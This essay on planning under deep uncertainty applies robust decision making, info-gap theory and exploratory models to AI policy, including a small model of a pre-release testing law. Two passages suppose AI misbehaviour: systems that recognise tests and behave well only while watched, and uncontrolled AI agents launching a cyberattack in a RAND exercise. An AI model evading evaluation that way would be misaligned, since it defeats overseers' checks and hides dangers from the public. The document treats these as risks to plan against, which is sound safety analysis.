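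A foundation that cares about expected value should split its money if each area has diminishing returns, but uncertainty about the date is not a sufficient reason by itself. In the table, an exact average of A and B would score 40, 47.5 and 55, and its expected value would never be higher than that of the better of the two. C, the split, scores slightly more than this average in the early and middle futures, as it would if the first projects funded in each area did the most good. C is the best option at some probabilities only because of this advantage.

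### Whether robustness depends on hidden probabilities

Many researchers who study deep uncertainty recommend robust satisficing, which roughly means choosing the plan that does acceptably across the widest range of futures. The philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2020) ask in *Tough enough?* whether this advice really avoids probabilities. They agree that following a best guess is a problem, because a plan that is best on one guess may be disastrous on another that the evidence also allows.

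Mogensen and Thorstad picture the planner's uncertainty as a committee whose members each hold a precise probability. Suppose the foundation's committee members give an early arrival probabilities from 10% to 60%, and each splits the remaining probability equally among the other futures. A rule that permits any plan ranked first by at least one member doesn't help, because it permits A, B and C. A stricter rule that permits only a plan every member ranks first would permit none of them. A planner could also judge each plan by the view of the member most pessimistic about it, but then the views in between make no difference. Mogensen and Thorstad think this gives extreme views too much influence.

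The natural alternative is to prefer a plan that more of the committee supports. But that requires deciding how much each member counts, and these weights look like probabilities of probabilities. The statistician Leonard Savage pointed out that a person who has such weights can use them to average the members' probabilities. If the foundation gives equal weight to Ord's 20% and Greenblatt's 50%, its own probability of an early arrival is 35%. It can then maximise expected value as usual, which narrowly favours B.

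The method's history makes this worry more pressing. Lempert and Myles Collins say robust satisficing was inspired by Martin Starr's 1966 "domain criterion", which explicitly gives every possible set of probabilities equal weight and selects the plan that ranks first for the largest share of them. In a simplified version, where p can be anything from 0 to 100% and the remaining probability is shared equally, A ranks first over 53% of the range, B over 36% and C over 11%. The foundation would choose A, because the rule gives a 95% chance of early arrival the same weight as a 20% chance.

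Mogensen and Thorstad offer a reply on behalf of robust satisficing. Weights on a set of probability assignments are themselves probabilities only if exactly one of those assignments is correct. Some philosophers hold that vague evidence calls for a vague opinion, and that no single assignment is correct. In that case, the weights measure how widely a plan is supported, not how likely anything is. Mogensen and Thorstad aren't sure how persuasive this reply is, partly because the RAND literature often describes probabilities as unknown, which suggests that a correct one exists.

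The reply works even less well when analysts count futures, as they do in most RDM studies, because exactly one future will happen. On the foundation's table, B reaches 55 in two futures and A in one. But an analyst could divide the early period into 2027, 2028 and 2029–2030. If the scores stay the same in each part, A reaches 55 in three futures out of five and B still in two, so the ranking reverses even though nothing about AI has changed.

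The worst-case rule and the regret rule avoid this problem because they don't count futures, but they still imply probabilities in a sense. Theorems in statistics show that, under certain conditions, a plan that no alternative beats in every future has the highest expected value for some set of probabilities. Someone who chooses C acts as if she gives an early arrival a probability between 36% and 47% and splits the rest equally among the other futures. She need not believe that figure, but if she finds it absurd, she should probably reconsider why she wants C.

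RDM's developers can reply that they are not offering a decision rule. Mogensen and Thorstad quote a 2006 paper in which Lempert and colleagues write that the method "does not determine the best strategy" but reduces a complicated problem to a few trade-offs. Helgeson similarly thinks these methods mainly help people work out which plans and which differences between futures to consider, whereas decision theorists mostly study the choice that follows. Mogensen and Thorstad answer that analysts need some idea of a good decision to know which information to emphasise. Both points seem right. Mogensen and Thorstad's objection, like the earlier one about sampling, mainly affects claims that a plan succeeds in the most futures.

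### Why settle for an acceptable plan?

Mogensen and Thorstad's other challenge is to satisficing. A planner could look for the plan that is best under the widest range of assumptions, so she needs a reason to look for one that is merely acceptable. RDM researchers often cite the economist Herbert Simon, who introduced satisficing as a way to search. Someone who sees options one at a time can set a standard and stop at the first option that meets it, which saves the effort of looking further. Analysts do invent new plans during an RDM study, but they then compare the plans side by side, and at that point saving search effort is no longer a reason to ignore that one plan is better.

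Satisficing without that reason can lead to odd choices. Suppose the foundation has another plan that scores 46, 51 and 56, one point more than C in every future. With a standard of 45, both plans pass in every future, so a satisficer may choose C. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest an easy fix, which is to treat the standard as a minimum and use other grounds, such as ruling out inferior plans, to choose among those that pass.

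They also give a better argument for satisficing, from the study of elections. Suppose 60% of a committee prefers a carbon tax with subsidies and 40% prefers a tax alone. If someone adds a second version with a more generous subsidy, the 60% may split evenly between the two versions, letting the tax alone win with 40%. Approval voting avoids this because members can vote for every option they find acceptable. Robust satisficing resembles approval voting, whereas Starr's rule resembles an ordinary election. This matters for policy because planners can always divide one policy into several slightly different ones.

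The argument supports satisficing only if the standard is fixed. RDM analysts often define an acceptable plan by its regret, which depends on the other plans available. Suppose the foundation also considers Plan D, which funds only projects that take decades and scores 0, 40 and 130. D's largest regret is 70, so the foundation rejects it. But D raises the best late score from 90 to 130. C's largest regret therefore rises to 75, while B's stays at 60. The foundation should now switch from C to B because of a plan it has rejected.

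Mogensen and Thorstad consider this a reason to give up regret-based standards. They add that regret is a poor measure of catastrophe. If the planet became uninhabitable and nobody could have prevented it, every policy would have zero regret, even though the result would be catastrophic. For risks of that kind, they favour a fixed standard.

RAND defends regret on the grounds that decision-makers want choices that won't look foolish in hindsight compared with the alternatives. Ord regards that desire as a source of error. Wiblin says one of the mistakes he sees most often is choosing a plan that minimises regret instead of one that maximises impact. A person may feel foolish when AI makes her five-year project obsolete, but the project could still have been the right choice given what she knew. This is a good argument against choosing plans to avoid embarrassment, but a weaker one against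 using regret to measure lost value, which a committee may reasonably do when its members reject each other's probabilities.

Mogensen and Thorstad acknowledge that the case for satisficing is incomplete. Approval voting may be better than an ordinary election, but other voting methods need no standard of acceptability and might be better still.

### The dispute over info-gap theory

A planner who uses info-gap theory doesn't count futures. For each plan, she calculates:

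robustness = the largest error in her best estimate at which the plan is still sure to meet the required standard

Suppose the foundation's best estimate of the probability of an early arrival is 20%, with the remaining probability split equally, and it requires an expected value of at least 50. B meets this requirement until the true probability of an early arrival reaches 36%, so the estimate can be off by 16 percentage points. With C, the estimate can be off by about 13 points, and A falls short even if the estimate is right. The foundation should therefore choose B. But if its best estimate is 60%, only A meets the requirement, and the estimate can be off by 10 points.

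The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has attacked the theory for this dependence on the estimate, calling it "voodoo decision theory". Its developer, Yakov Ben-Haim, recommends it for severe uncertainty, where the estimate is likely to be badly wrong. Sniedovich argues that a test which starts from a bad estimate and works outwards reveals little about futures far from it. Engineers use similar calculations to check how a design copes with small disturbances, and he thinks the method suits only that purpose. He also argues that the theory is a version of the old worst-case rule, although Ben-Haim presents it as different.

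Ben-Haim replies that he looks for a good enough result rather than the worst case among all possibilities, which may have no limit. Defenders of his method add that the estimate is the best one available, so it is useful to know how wrong it can be. Some conservation biologists have found the method helpful for focusing discussion when they know little about a species.

Both sides are partly right about the mathematics. Info-gap theory does use a worst-case calculation, but only within a given distance of the estimate. Sniedovich's practical objection is harder to answer. The method works well if the truth is probably near the estimate, as it might be for the strength of a beam. But forecasters' best estimates of AI timelines are decades apart, and a planner who starts from 2028 may never examine the futures that worry someone who starts from 2050. She could repeat the calculation from several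 starting points, which would make her method more like RDM.

Every calculation for the foundation also relied on scores that somebody had to supply, and Ord's approach needs them as much as the others do. He can estimate the chance that a book comes out too late, but to compare the book with a quicker project, he also has to know how much good each would do.

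## Are there models of AI development good enough to test plans with?

The foundation in the previous example had to guess its scores, whereas a water agency can calculate them with a simulation. To do the same for AI, analysts would need a model that turns a policy and a set of assumptions into a result people care about, such as the chance that a company loses control of an AI system. The model would have to include the steps by which the policy could work or fail, but it would not have to forecast the result.

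### Models for predicting and models for exploring

RAND's *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993), by Steven Bankes, distinguishes two uses of models that people often confuse. Researchers build a consolidative model by combining what they know about a system, then use it to predict what the system will do. They can also use models for exploration, as in robust decision making, where they don't treat any single run as a forecast.

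How a model can legitimately be used depends on whether anyone can check its predictions. Bankes (1992) points out in *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis* that some enormous programs written with primitive tools have been very successful, including digital wind tunnels and simulations of nuclear explosions. Engineers could compare the results of these programs with experiments, but nobody can stage a world war several times to check a model of combat.

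Bankes illustrates the danger with an invented story. US military chiefs commission a combat simulation that includes every detail that might matter. It has millions of lines of code and hundreds of thousands of inputs, so analysts can run only a few cases and struggle to explain the results. Then someone finds that a small change in one input reverses the outcome. The project eventually collapses, and work begins on its successor. Without experiments, adding detail only makes a model look realistic, but the designers thought it made theirs more accurate.

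He recommends starting with a specific question and building several small models, adding detail only where it affects the answer. Such models can help people work through a complicated argument, but having worked it out in a model is not a reason to accept it.

An unvalidated model can still help people choose between plans. For example, analysts might test a proposed chip inspection scheme under best-case assumptions, with honest officials, good equipment and plenty of staff. If a secret AI project still escapes detection in every run, they can reject the scheme without knowing which assumptions are true, provided the model includes the ways inspectors could find the project.

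That condition is hard to meet, because modellers tend to describe in detail whatever they know how to model and leave out the rest. Bankes lists this among the main sources of bias in policy models. AI researchers have many measurements of what AI systems can do and far fewer of what safety measures achieve, so their models are likely to cover capabilities in more detail than the effects of safety measures. *Building Confidence in Exploratory Models* adds that many standard tests of simulation models still apply when the model has not been fitted to data, but most of these tests are insufficient.

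### A century of policy in a small model

Lempert, Popper and Bankes used a very simple model for RAND's 2003 study of sustainable development. They looked at several more detailed world models, but none could produce a wide enough range of futures, and the complicated ones were hard to modify. They settled on one called Wonderland, divided its world into a rich North and a poorer South, and ended up with 43 inputs. It works roughly like this:

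1. Population and wealth grow, which tends to increase pollution.
2. Innovation reduces the pollution from each unit of output, at a yearly pace called the decoupling rate.
3. If pollution passes a threshold that nobody can observe in advance, the environment can support fewer people.
4. Environmental damage can then slow the economy and raise death rates.

Pollution grows at roughly the growth rate of output minus the decoupling rate. If output grows by 3% a year and the decoupling rate is 1%, pollution rises by about 2% a year, or sevenfold in a century. If the decoupling rate is 4%, pollution falls. The researchers limited the inputs to values that let the model reproduce past trends and a range of published forecasts.

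They began with 16 fixed policies, which raised the decoupling rate by 0, 1, 2 or 4 percentage points in each region. They judged each policy by four measures, which covered either the North or the whole world and either included or left out the environment. Every policy failed badly in many futures by at least one measure. A one-point increase everywhere did well if only the North's income and life expectancy counted, but badly if the world's environment counted too. Larger increases did better when the danger was serious, but wasted money when the problem would mostly have gone away without them.

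The researchers then tried policies that adapt. The best one, which they named Safety Valve, sets near-term pollution targets and relaxes them if they become too expensive. It had high regret in only 51 of 2,278 futures. In those 51, the best alternative was to enforce the targets whatever they cost. To prefer that alternative overall, a government would have to consider each of the 51 nearly ten times as likely as each of the other futures. This can be converted into a total probability:

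(10 × 51) ÷ (2,227 + 10 × 51) ≈ 19%

So a government that gives the 51 futures a combined chance well below 19% should choose Safety Valve, if it trusts the model.

To find out how far they could trust the Safety Valve policy, the researchers asked a panel of RAND experts for surprises that might defeat it. The panel suggested a technological leap, a global epidemic, and future generations who live in virtual worlds and no longer care about anything familiar to people today. Changing the model's inputs was not enough to represent these, so the researchers changed its equations. Safety Valve still did well. With the technological leap, the alternative policy became better when each future in which Safety Valve failed was only five times as likely as each of the others, a combined chance of about 12%.

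This result is fairly encouraging for simple models, but RAND's researchers thought the panel could have found more damaging surprises with more time or bigger changes to the model. In Safety Valve's worst future, epidemics devastate the South while its leaders place no value on human health. Better public health might have prevented this, but the researchers couldn't test that because Wonderland contains no health policy. They judged that the model produced varied enough futures but left out crucial parts of the problem, and they made no policy recommendations.

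### Proposals to do the same for AI

Several people want to build an exploratory model for AI policy. A plan from 2023 would use an agent-based model, a simulation in which actors such as governments, companies, campaign groups and users follow their own rules and respond to each other. A search algorithm would look for combinations of measures, such as transparency rules and money for safety research, that balance several goals. Analysts would then test these combinations in tens of thousands of futures. The plan's author called it a rough sketch, and most of the actors' rules still had to be worked out. Those rules are the difficult part, because they determine, for example, how a company responds to a new law.

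A June 2026 proposal focuses more on who would use such a model. Its author had seen no computational exploratory modelling in AI governance, and suggested a free base model that think tanks could adapt, perhaps with a consultancy's help. One example is a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. What a think tank should recommend might depend on whether the chip factories survive, whether America has stockpiled chips, and whether the Dutch government restricts exports of the machines that make them. Five such questions with three possible answers each give 243 combinations, far too many to write up as stories. The author also noted that think tanks using the same model would all repeat its mistakes.

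Jonas, Echo and colleagues are developing Explore Policy, a tool in which AI-driven agents would play the groups that a policy affects. They think current forecasts include too little about the conditions that lead to an outcome. A minister who is told that the chance of catastrophe is 1.6%, for example, does not learn what would have to go wrong or where she could intervene. To illustrate the tool, the researchers compare two societies. AI raises employment by 5% where wealth is evenly spread and cuts it by 15% where it is not. They state that these cases do not come from real simulations, so the numbers are not evidence about AI.

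Their argument that the tool is feasible relies partly on a 2005 incident in the online game *World of Warcraft*, when a programming error let a disease spread among players, who reacted in ways that standard epidemic models leave out. They also cite a Stanford experiment in which 25 AI-driven characters developed social behaviour that nobody had scripted. Both examples are good evidence that interacting people or programs can surprise a designer, but much weaker evidence that a simulated regulator would behave like a real one.

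In *Tools and techniques for developing policies for complex and uncertain systems*, Bankes (2002) describes agent-based models as examples of complex adaptive systems, whose behaviour no simpler model can accurately predict in detail. If the politics of AI is also such a system, simulating more actors will not produce a reliable forecast, though it could help people find consequences they had overlooked.

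### What existing models of AI calculate

Researchers have built quantitative models of AI development, mostly to study how fast it will go. In 2025, the research institute Epoch AI released GATE, which connects AI to the wider economy. In the model, investment pays for chips and better software, which allow developers to train more capable AI. More capable AI automates more kinds of work, and the extra output can pay for further investment. Users can change the assumptions and see how growth responds, but they cannot test whether a safety rule would prevent an accident.

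The AI Futures Project's model covers research inside AI companies. Progress in the model depends on computing power for experiments, the labour of programming them, and skill in choosing which to run. AI gradually takes over the programming and then gets better at choosing experiments, while new improvements become harder to find. The model produces dates for milestones such as fully automated coding, and an estimate of how quickly AI improves afterwards.

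*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models how AI speeds up its own development, using networks of causes and effects. It finds that acceleration depends on the product of the elasticities around each feedback loop, where an elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another changes by 1%.

A simplified example with one loop and invented numbers shows why the product of the elasticities matters. Suppose a 10% improvement in AI raises research output by 4%, and 10% more research output improves AI by 15%. The elasticities are 0.4 and 1.5, and their product is 0.6. An initial improvement of 10% therefore leads to another of 6%, then 3.6%, and so on, with the improvements shrinking toward zero and AI ending up roughly 25% better. If the product were 1.2, the improvements would keep growing, from 10% to 12%, then 14.4%,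 and so on.

In what they call a back-of-the-envelope calculation, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loops are not yet strong enough to make acceleration self-sustaining, though the loops seem to be getting stronger. METR reported two months later that AI was already speeding up progress at Anthropic considerably. Both can be true, since in the example AI more than doubles the initial gain even though the product is only 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues also allow for AI that gets better at the benchmarks for AI research without improving as much at other valuable work. A planner could use their approach in an exploratory way, testing a policy with products both above and below 1.

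Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) is closer to policy. It models the race between the United States and China as a series of games, starting with a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would gain from cooperating. In this game, both economies grow fastest if the countries cooperate, but they end up sabotaging each other. The situation gets worse when Root adds decisive new weapons, repeated rounds or the option of striking first. When he adds dangers that accumulate, such as misuse or AI with the wrong goals, cooperation may become possible.

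An example with invented payoffs shows how this could happen. America's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| America cooperates | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| America sabotages | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each country gets one point more by sabotaging, whatever the other does. Suppose each country's sabotage also makes a disaster more likely, which lowers both countries' expected scores by c points. Each country still does better by sabotaging if c is less than 1, but does better by cooperating if c is greater than 1. An adviser using this game would therefore need to know how much a hostile race adds to the danger from AI. Root describes the risks of AGI as not yet quantified.

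| Model | Main inputs | Result | What a policymaker could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GATE | Computing power needed to automate work; progress in chips and software | Economic growth and the share of work automated | Investment in AI |
| AI Futures Project's model | Computing power, programming labour and research skill | Dates of milestones and the speed of later progress | Computing power available for research |
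| Cunningham and colleagues | Strength of each link in the feedback loops | Whether AI progress accelerates | Any link that a rule could weaken |
| Root | How much each country gains or loses from each outcome | The strategies the countries are likely to choose | Rewards and penalties that alter those gains |

A government could use these models to study how a limit on computing power might delay a milestone. To learn whether the delay would make anyone safer, it would need another model that links the extra time to safety work, and safety work to fewer accidents. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project planned something similar. It mapped the arguments about AI risk and intended to turn the map into a model that calculates the probability of a catastrophe from experts' estimates. That would suit Ord's way of planning, but the estimates would still come mostly from judgement.

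### One AI policy in XLRM form

Consider a law under which outside inspectors must test each highly capable AI system before its developer can use or release it. Analysts could sort the problem into uncertainties, levers, relationships and measures, as the Inland Empire researchers did for water:

| Part | Testing law |
|---|---|
| X, uncertainties | How fast AI improves; how close and how careful the nearest rival is; how many dangerous faults the tests can reveal |
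| L, levers | Which systems the law covers; how long inspectors have; whether they can block a release; the penalties for evasion |
| R, relationships | The steps from the law to a safer or more dangerous release |
| M, measures | The chance of a catastrophe; the length of the delay; the cost to developers |

The table is easy to fill in except for R, which must contain the links below. The right-hand column is a rough judgement of what supports each link.

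| Link | What supports it |
|---|---|
| More computing power and research make AI more capable | Many measurements, though people disagree about where the trends lead |
| More capable AI speeds up AI research | Some measurements, many of them from inside companies |
| The law makes developers submit their systems | Experience in other industries and little in AI |
| Tests reveal a dangerous fault | Experiments with known faults, but no count of the faults that every test misses |
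| The developer repairs or withholds a faulty system | A small number of cases |
| The delay lets a rival release a system first | Estimates of companies' leads, plus assumptions about how rivals react |
| A fault that nobody finds leads to a catastrophe | Theory and argument, with no catastrophe to learn from |

The evidence is strongest for the links about capabilities and weaker for those nearer the outcome. Reservoir planning is closer to the reverse, because rainfall is much less certain than the effect of building a larger reservoir.

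### A small model of the testing law

Missing data does not prevent anyone from building a rough model. The one below has three uncertain inputs:

- s is the share of dangerous systems that the law stops, either because the developer repairs them or because it withholds them.
- r is the chance that the delay lets a less careful rival release its system first.
- m is how many times as likely the rival's system is to cause a catastrophe as the developer's untested one.

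Assume that whichever system comes out first decides what happens. The risk with the law, divided by the risk without it, is then:

(1 − r) × (1 − s) + r × m

The law helps if the result is below 1. Suppose it stops half of the dangerous systems, the rival's system is twice as dangerous, and the delay lets the rival go first 20% of the time. The result is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.8, so the law reduces the risk by 20%. If the law stops only a tenth of the dangerous systems, the result is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.12, and the law increases the risk by 12%.

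Rearranging the formula gives the highest value of r at which the law still does no harm, which is s ÷ (s + m − 1):

| Dangerous systems that the law stops | Highest r if the rival's system is twice as dangerous | Highest r if it is four times as dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 3% |
| 50% | 33% | 14% |
| 90% | 47% | 23% |

The chance that the developer's system is dangerous cancels out, so someone who puts it at 2% and someone who puts it at 20% should agree about whether the law reduces the risk, provided they agree on the other three numbers. They may still disagree about whether the reduction justifies the law's drawbacks.

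Inspectors who catch only a few dangerous systems can easily do more harm than good if a careless rival is close behind. The table suggests that a government could improve the law by beginning with quick tests, or by applying it to the rival as well. Most experts could probably have thought of this without a formula, but the formula gives a rough estimate of how good the tests have to be for a given risk of being overtaken.

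### Whether safety outcomes are the larger gap

In this small model, the answer depends on what the tests achieve and how rivals respond. The formula compares two choices at a single moment, so it leaves out the date when advanced AI arrives, and this omission does not prove that the date is unimportant. That limits how much the model supports the hypothesis that policymakers know less about the effects of safety policies than about capability trends.

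The date matters much more for a policy that takes years to put in place, such as developing verification technology for a treaty between America and China. For a programme like this, capability forecasts are at least as important as knowledge about safety.

Capability models have also made large errors, as METR's report showed for the AI Futures Project's model, so researchers who want better models shouldn't treat capability modeling as solved.

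Still, the group found its error within three months because it could compare the model with measurements. Nobody can check in a comparable way whether a testing law halves the risk of catastrophe, since a catastrophe might not have happened even without the law. Researchers can run partial checks, such as planting known faults in an AI system and counting how many the inspectors find. This gives some information about s, but it doesn't show whether inspectors would find faults of a kind nobody has thought to plant.

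The two forecasters who extended Karnofsky's Magma scenario assumed roughly the same date for transformative AI but differed greatly on what extra safety work would achieve. Two people are a very small sample, but if others disagree as widely, better timeline forecasts would leave much of the policy dispute unresolved.

The hypothesis therefore seems right for policies that can take effect quickly but doubtful for those with long lead times. In both cases, planners cannot use a model that covers only capabilities to rank safety policies by how much safer they make people.

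### Is a rough model enough to find a plan's weak points?

People who favour rough models can point to Wonderland. It has only a few equations, but researchers used it to show that no fixed policy did well by all four measures and to design an adaptive one that passed most of their tests. A model can also reveal a plan's weakness without being accurate enough to measure the risk. If the testing law does harm in part of the plausible range, its designers have something to fix, even if they cannot tell how likely that part is. Critics of a rough model can propose changes to it and run it again, which is harder to do with an expert's unexplained opinion.

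The objection is that a rough model may leave out the mechanism that determines the result. The formula for the testing law treats s, the share of dangerous faults that inspectors catch, as a single number. But AI systems might become better at recognising tests as they become more capable, and behave well only while inspectors are watching. Then s would fall as the danger grew. Inspectors who had caught half of the dangerous faults in earlier systems might catch a tenth in the next one, and with the other numbers from the example, the law would change from reducing the risk by 20% to increasing it by 12%. An analyst who varied s from 10% to 90% would see both results, but she would not learn that inspectors' success with current systems is a poor guide to how they will do with later ones.

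She could add this mechanism once somebody had thought of it, as the RAND researchers did with their panel's surprises. But AI may fail in ways nobody has suggested yet. Water planners face this problem too, as the wear on the Thames Barrier suggests, but they have decades of experience with barriers and rivers. Much of the danger from AI comes from systems that do not exist yet and may work differently from current ones.

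This objection is strongest against using a rough model to approve a plan, because passing shows only that the plan survives the problems someone included in the model. It also applies to ranking two plans, since a missing mechanism may affect one much more than the other. But if a plan fails in the model through a mechanism that critics find credible, its designers should deal with the failure, whatever else the model omits.

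Researchers could test how serious the omissions are by having several teams separately model the same three or four AI policies, with each team choosing its own mechanisms. If the policies failed under similar conditions in most of the models, that would be some reason to think rough models are good enough to find weak points. If the ranking of the policies reversed whenever a team added one credible mechanism, such as AI that recognises when it is being tested, it would be better to spend money on studying that mechanism than on simulating more futures.

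Agreement between teams could also mean that they all missed the same thing. A more demanding test would use AI rules that are already in force. Teams would get only the information available before a rule took effect, and would list the conditions in which they expected it to fail. A separate group of experts would do the same without a model. If the teams with models identified more of the failures that happened, without many more false alarms, the case for rough models would be much stronger. The failures would mostly be ordinary ones, such as companies missing deadlines or finding loopholes, so even a good result wouldn't show how well the models deal with a loss of control over AI.

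## Can the methods be used on AI without a quantitative model?

In both robust decision making and adaptive pathways, people do a lot of the work themselves. They have to agree on a goal, list what they can't control, think of plans and argue about which weaknesses matter. A group planning for AI could do all of this without a quantitative model, but it could not search thousands of futures for the conditions in which a plan fails. In the Inland Empire study, that search found things people had missed.

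### What people can do without a computer

The steps divide roughly like this:

| Step | How a group can do it by judgement | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Framing the decision | Sort it into uncertainties, levers, relationships and measures | Little, although the relationships remain a written account of causes |
| Stress-testing a plan | Argue through a few written futures | Most combinations of conditions |
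| Scenario discovery | No real substitute, because the search compares hundreds of runs | A result that can contradict the experts |
| Regret | Rank the plans within each written future | The size of each shortfall, and any count across futures |
| Pathways map | Estimate when each action stops working and how long the next one takes | Reliable dates |

Dutch researchers drew their pathways map for the IJsselmeer largely by judgement. The map was still useful because it showed that people with different political outlooks could agree on a first step.

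The dates were less reliable. Newer model results suggested that current policy might last about 20 years longer than the researchers had estimated. A government that trusted the map would have prepared the next action too early, wasting money but not causing a water shortage. An equally large error in the other direction would be much worse, and AI strategists have fewer earlier studies to check their guesses against.

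### How many futures people can judge by hand

Corin Katzke of Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI risk, has proposed testing AI strategies in this way. He considers AI experts and practised forecasters unreliable on AI, so he wants strategists to judge each plan in several plausible futures. They would build these futures from a few features of the world that affect which plan is best, such as when advanced AI arrives. In his simplest example, he gets nine futures by combining three timelines from the economist Anton Korinek (business as usual, AGI in about 20 years, AGI in about 5) with three possibilities Anthropic has described for how hard it is to make AI safe.

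Crossing the features matters because they can interact, which a group would not notice if it judged them one at a time. Considering each feature separately, most people concerned about AI risk would prefer a late arrival to an early one, and an easy safety problem to a hard one. But if safety turned out to be easy, an early arrival might be better, since people would get the benefits sooner.

Katzke thinks people can reason directly about four to six features at most, depending on how many values each can take. He describes two studies that reached or passed this limit:

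- Hua and Belfield asked how well European competition law would work as AI develops. They had four variables with three values each and one with six, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 6 = 486 futures. They mostly considered the variables one at a time.
- Kilian and colleagues listed 14 features, which combine into 15,116,544 futures. They asked experts for forecasts of each feature, then used a computer to find four scenarios that best captured clusters in the answers.

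Kilian and colleagues produced a manageable set of four scenarios without a model of cause and effect. But the scenarios summarise what experts already expect, so they are unlikely to include a danger that the experts have overlooked.

Strategists also need a way to judge how a plan does in each future, and Katzke suggests two. A threat model describes a route to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, and a "theory of victory" describes how people might avoid one. He thinks theories of victory may be more useful, because it is easier to design a plan to reach one outcome than to avoid many. He also wants a victory to last. If a plan keeps the risk of catastrophe at 1% a year, the risk over a century is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Such a plan might still be worth adopting to gain time for a better one.

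Katzke does not test any strategy against the nine futures. He expects most strategies to work in some futures and fail in others, and strategists would then have to ask which group of futures is more likely. His method therefore returns to forecasts at the end, as robust decision making often does, but by then the strategists know which forecasts they need.

### RAND's simulated AI crises

RAND has used role-playing exercises, called "Day After AGI", to test decisions about AI. In these exercises, 10 to 16 participants typically play senior officials who advise the American president. A session lasts two hours and requires no preparation. The participants discuss how to respond to a crisis, then receive news that usually makes it worse, and discuss it again. The crisis takes place 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like today's, as in a nearcast.

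After about a year, Girven, who works on the exercises, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of participants' time. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now reports hundreds of simulations. The published reports cover a small part of these. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers the most runs, with ten exercises and 119 participants. Its scenario is a pandemic that starts when someone accidentally releases an AI-generated virus.

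Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, describe four runs of a crisis that comes close to a stress test. A cyberattack takes over vehicles, robots and infrastructure across the United States and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible until the second half, when participants learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried it out. Before that, their advice depended on whom they suspected:

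| Suspected attacker | Response that participants favoured |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and try to pre-empt further Chinese action, for instance in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Form a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| An AI agent that nobody controls | Work with China quickly to lock down networks |

The United States could hardly prepare to fight China while asking for its help, so participants looked for actions that made sense no matter who had attacked. They wanted to strengthen the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and plan how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

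Participants called these actions "no-regret", using "regret" more loosely than it is used in robust decision making. For example, isolating a data centre that turns out to be clean disrupts everyone who relies on it, so leaving it connected would have been better. Participants worried about such side effects but could not estimate them. Still, in two hours they identified both an uncertainty that changed their advice and some actions that depended less on it.

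*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports six runs whose results were even more like the output of scenario discovery. In the scenario, China begins a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year, and then an American company claims to have built it and asks the government for support. Participants who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China. Participants' advice also depended on how much time they thought was left.

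A discussion can reveal which assumptions a decision depends on, at least when people disagree about them. Assumptions that all the participants share are much harder to find this way. The participants may also differ from the people who would make the real decision. Of the 50 people in the four cyberattack runs, 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere, and only one run was made up entirely of current and former government officials.

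Smith and colleagues left comparisons between scenarios to later work. This is the most important missing step for a robust plan, because an action that helps no matter who launches a cyberattack may do nothing about a pandemic or a race with China. RAND has already run many exercises on different crises, so it could ask new groups to judge the same short list of actions in each crisis.

### Policies and strategies for many futures

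In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review of AGI forecasts, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) sort policies by how much they depend on when transformative AI arrives. They consider some investments worthwhile whether it comes in 2030, in 2050 or through a quite different technology. For governments, these include technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, and forums for international coordination. Other policies suit only some arrival dates. Strict near-term safety requirements suit an early arrival, while waiting to see what happens to jobs suits a later one.

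They also match policies to different kinds of evidence. Security measures should respond to what AI has been shown to do, even before anyone sells it. Help for workers can wait until effects on employment are visible, but governments should start setting up the programmes before people lose their jobs, because this takes years.

The review sorts the policies by judgement, without scoring them. AI models drafted most of the text, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it. The sorting may still be right, but readers have no calculation to check. The range of futures is also narrower than the word "robust" suggests. Sarma and colleagues largely assume that AI investment and progress continue, and do not develop a future in which AI stagnates. At the other extreme, they acknowledge that many of their preparations may not be ready in time if AI arrives within a few years.

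In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026), two writers on AI law, turn a similar list into a strategy. They argue that governments should avoid strict rules for now and spend heavily on becoming able to regulate well later. They assume that there is a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be like, that governments will have to oversee it to some extent, and that building the capacity to do so takes years.

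In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) are more concerned with war. They fear that countries will race recklessly if they believe that whoever reaches AGI first will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Their strategy aims to make the United States able to withstand whatever happens on the way to AGI, rather than to win the race or slow AI down. It draws on the way the Cold War nuclear rivalry became more stable.

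| | Radical Optionality | AGI Rideout |
|---|---|---|
| Futures considered | AI progress levels off; dangerous AI is imminent; the American government takes over AI development in a crash programme; development stays open and decentralised | A race for AGI, and in principle any path towards it; the published summary lists no separate test futures |
| Measure of success | Better chances of a good transition at little cost to innovation, with no scores | Avoiding strategic disaster and keeping long-term options open; the summary gives no scores |
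| Recommended actions | Reporting and transparency rules, audits, whistleblower protection, government testing, better security at AI companies, faster hiring of experts, rules that take effect only when a set condition occurs | Make the AI industry and the systems around it more resilient; develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled military capabilities |

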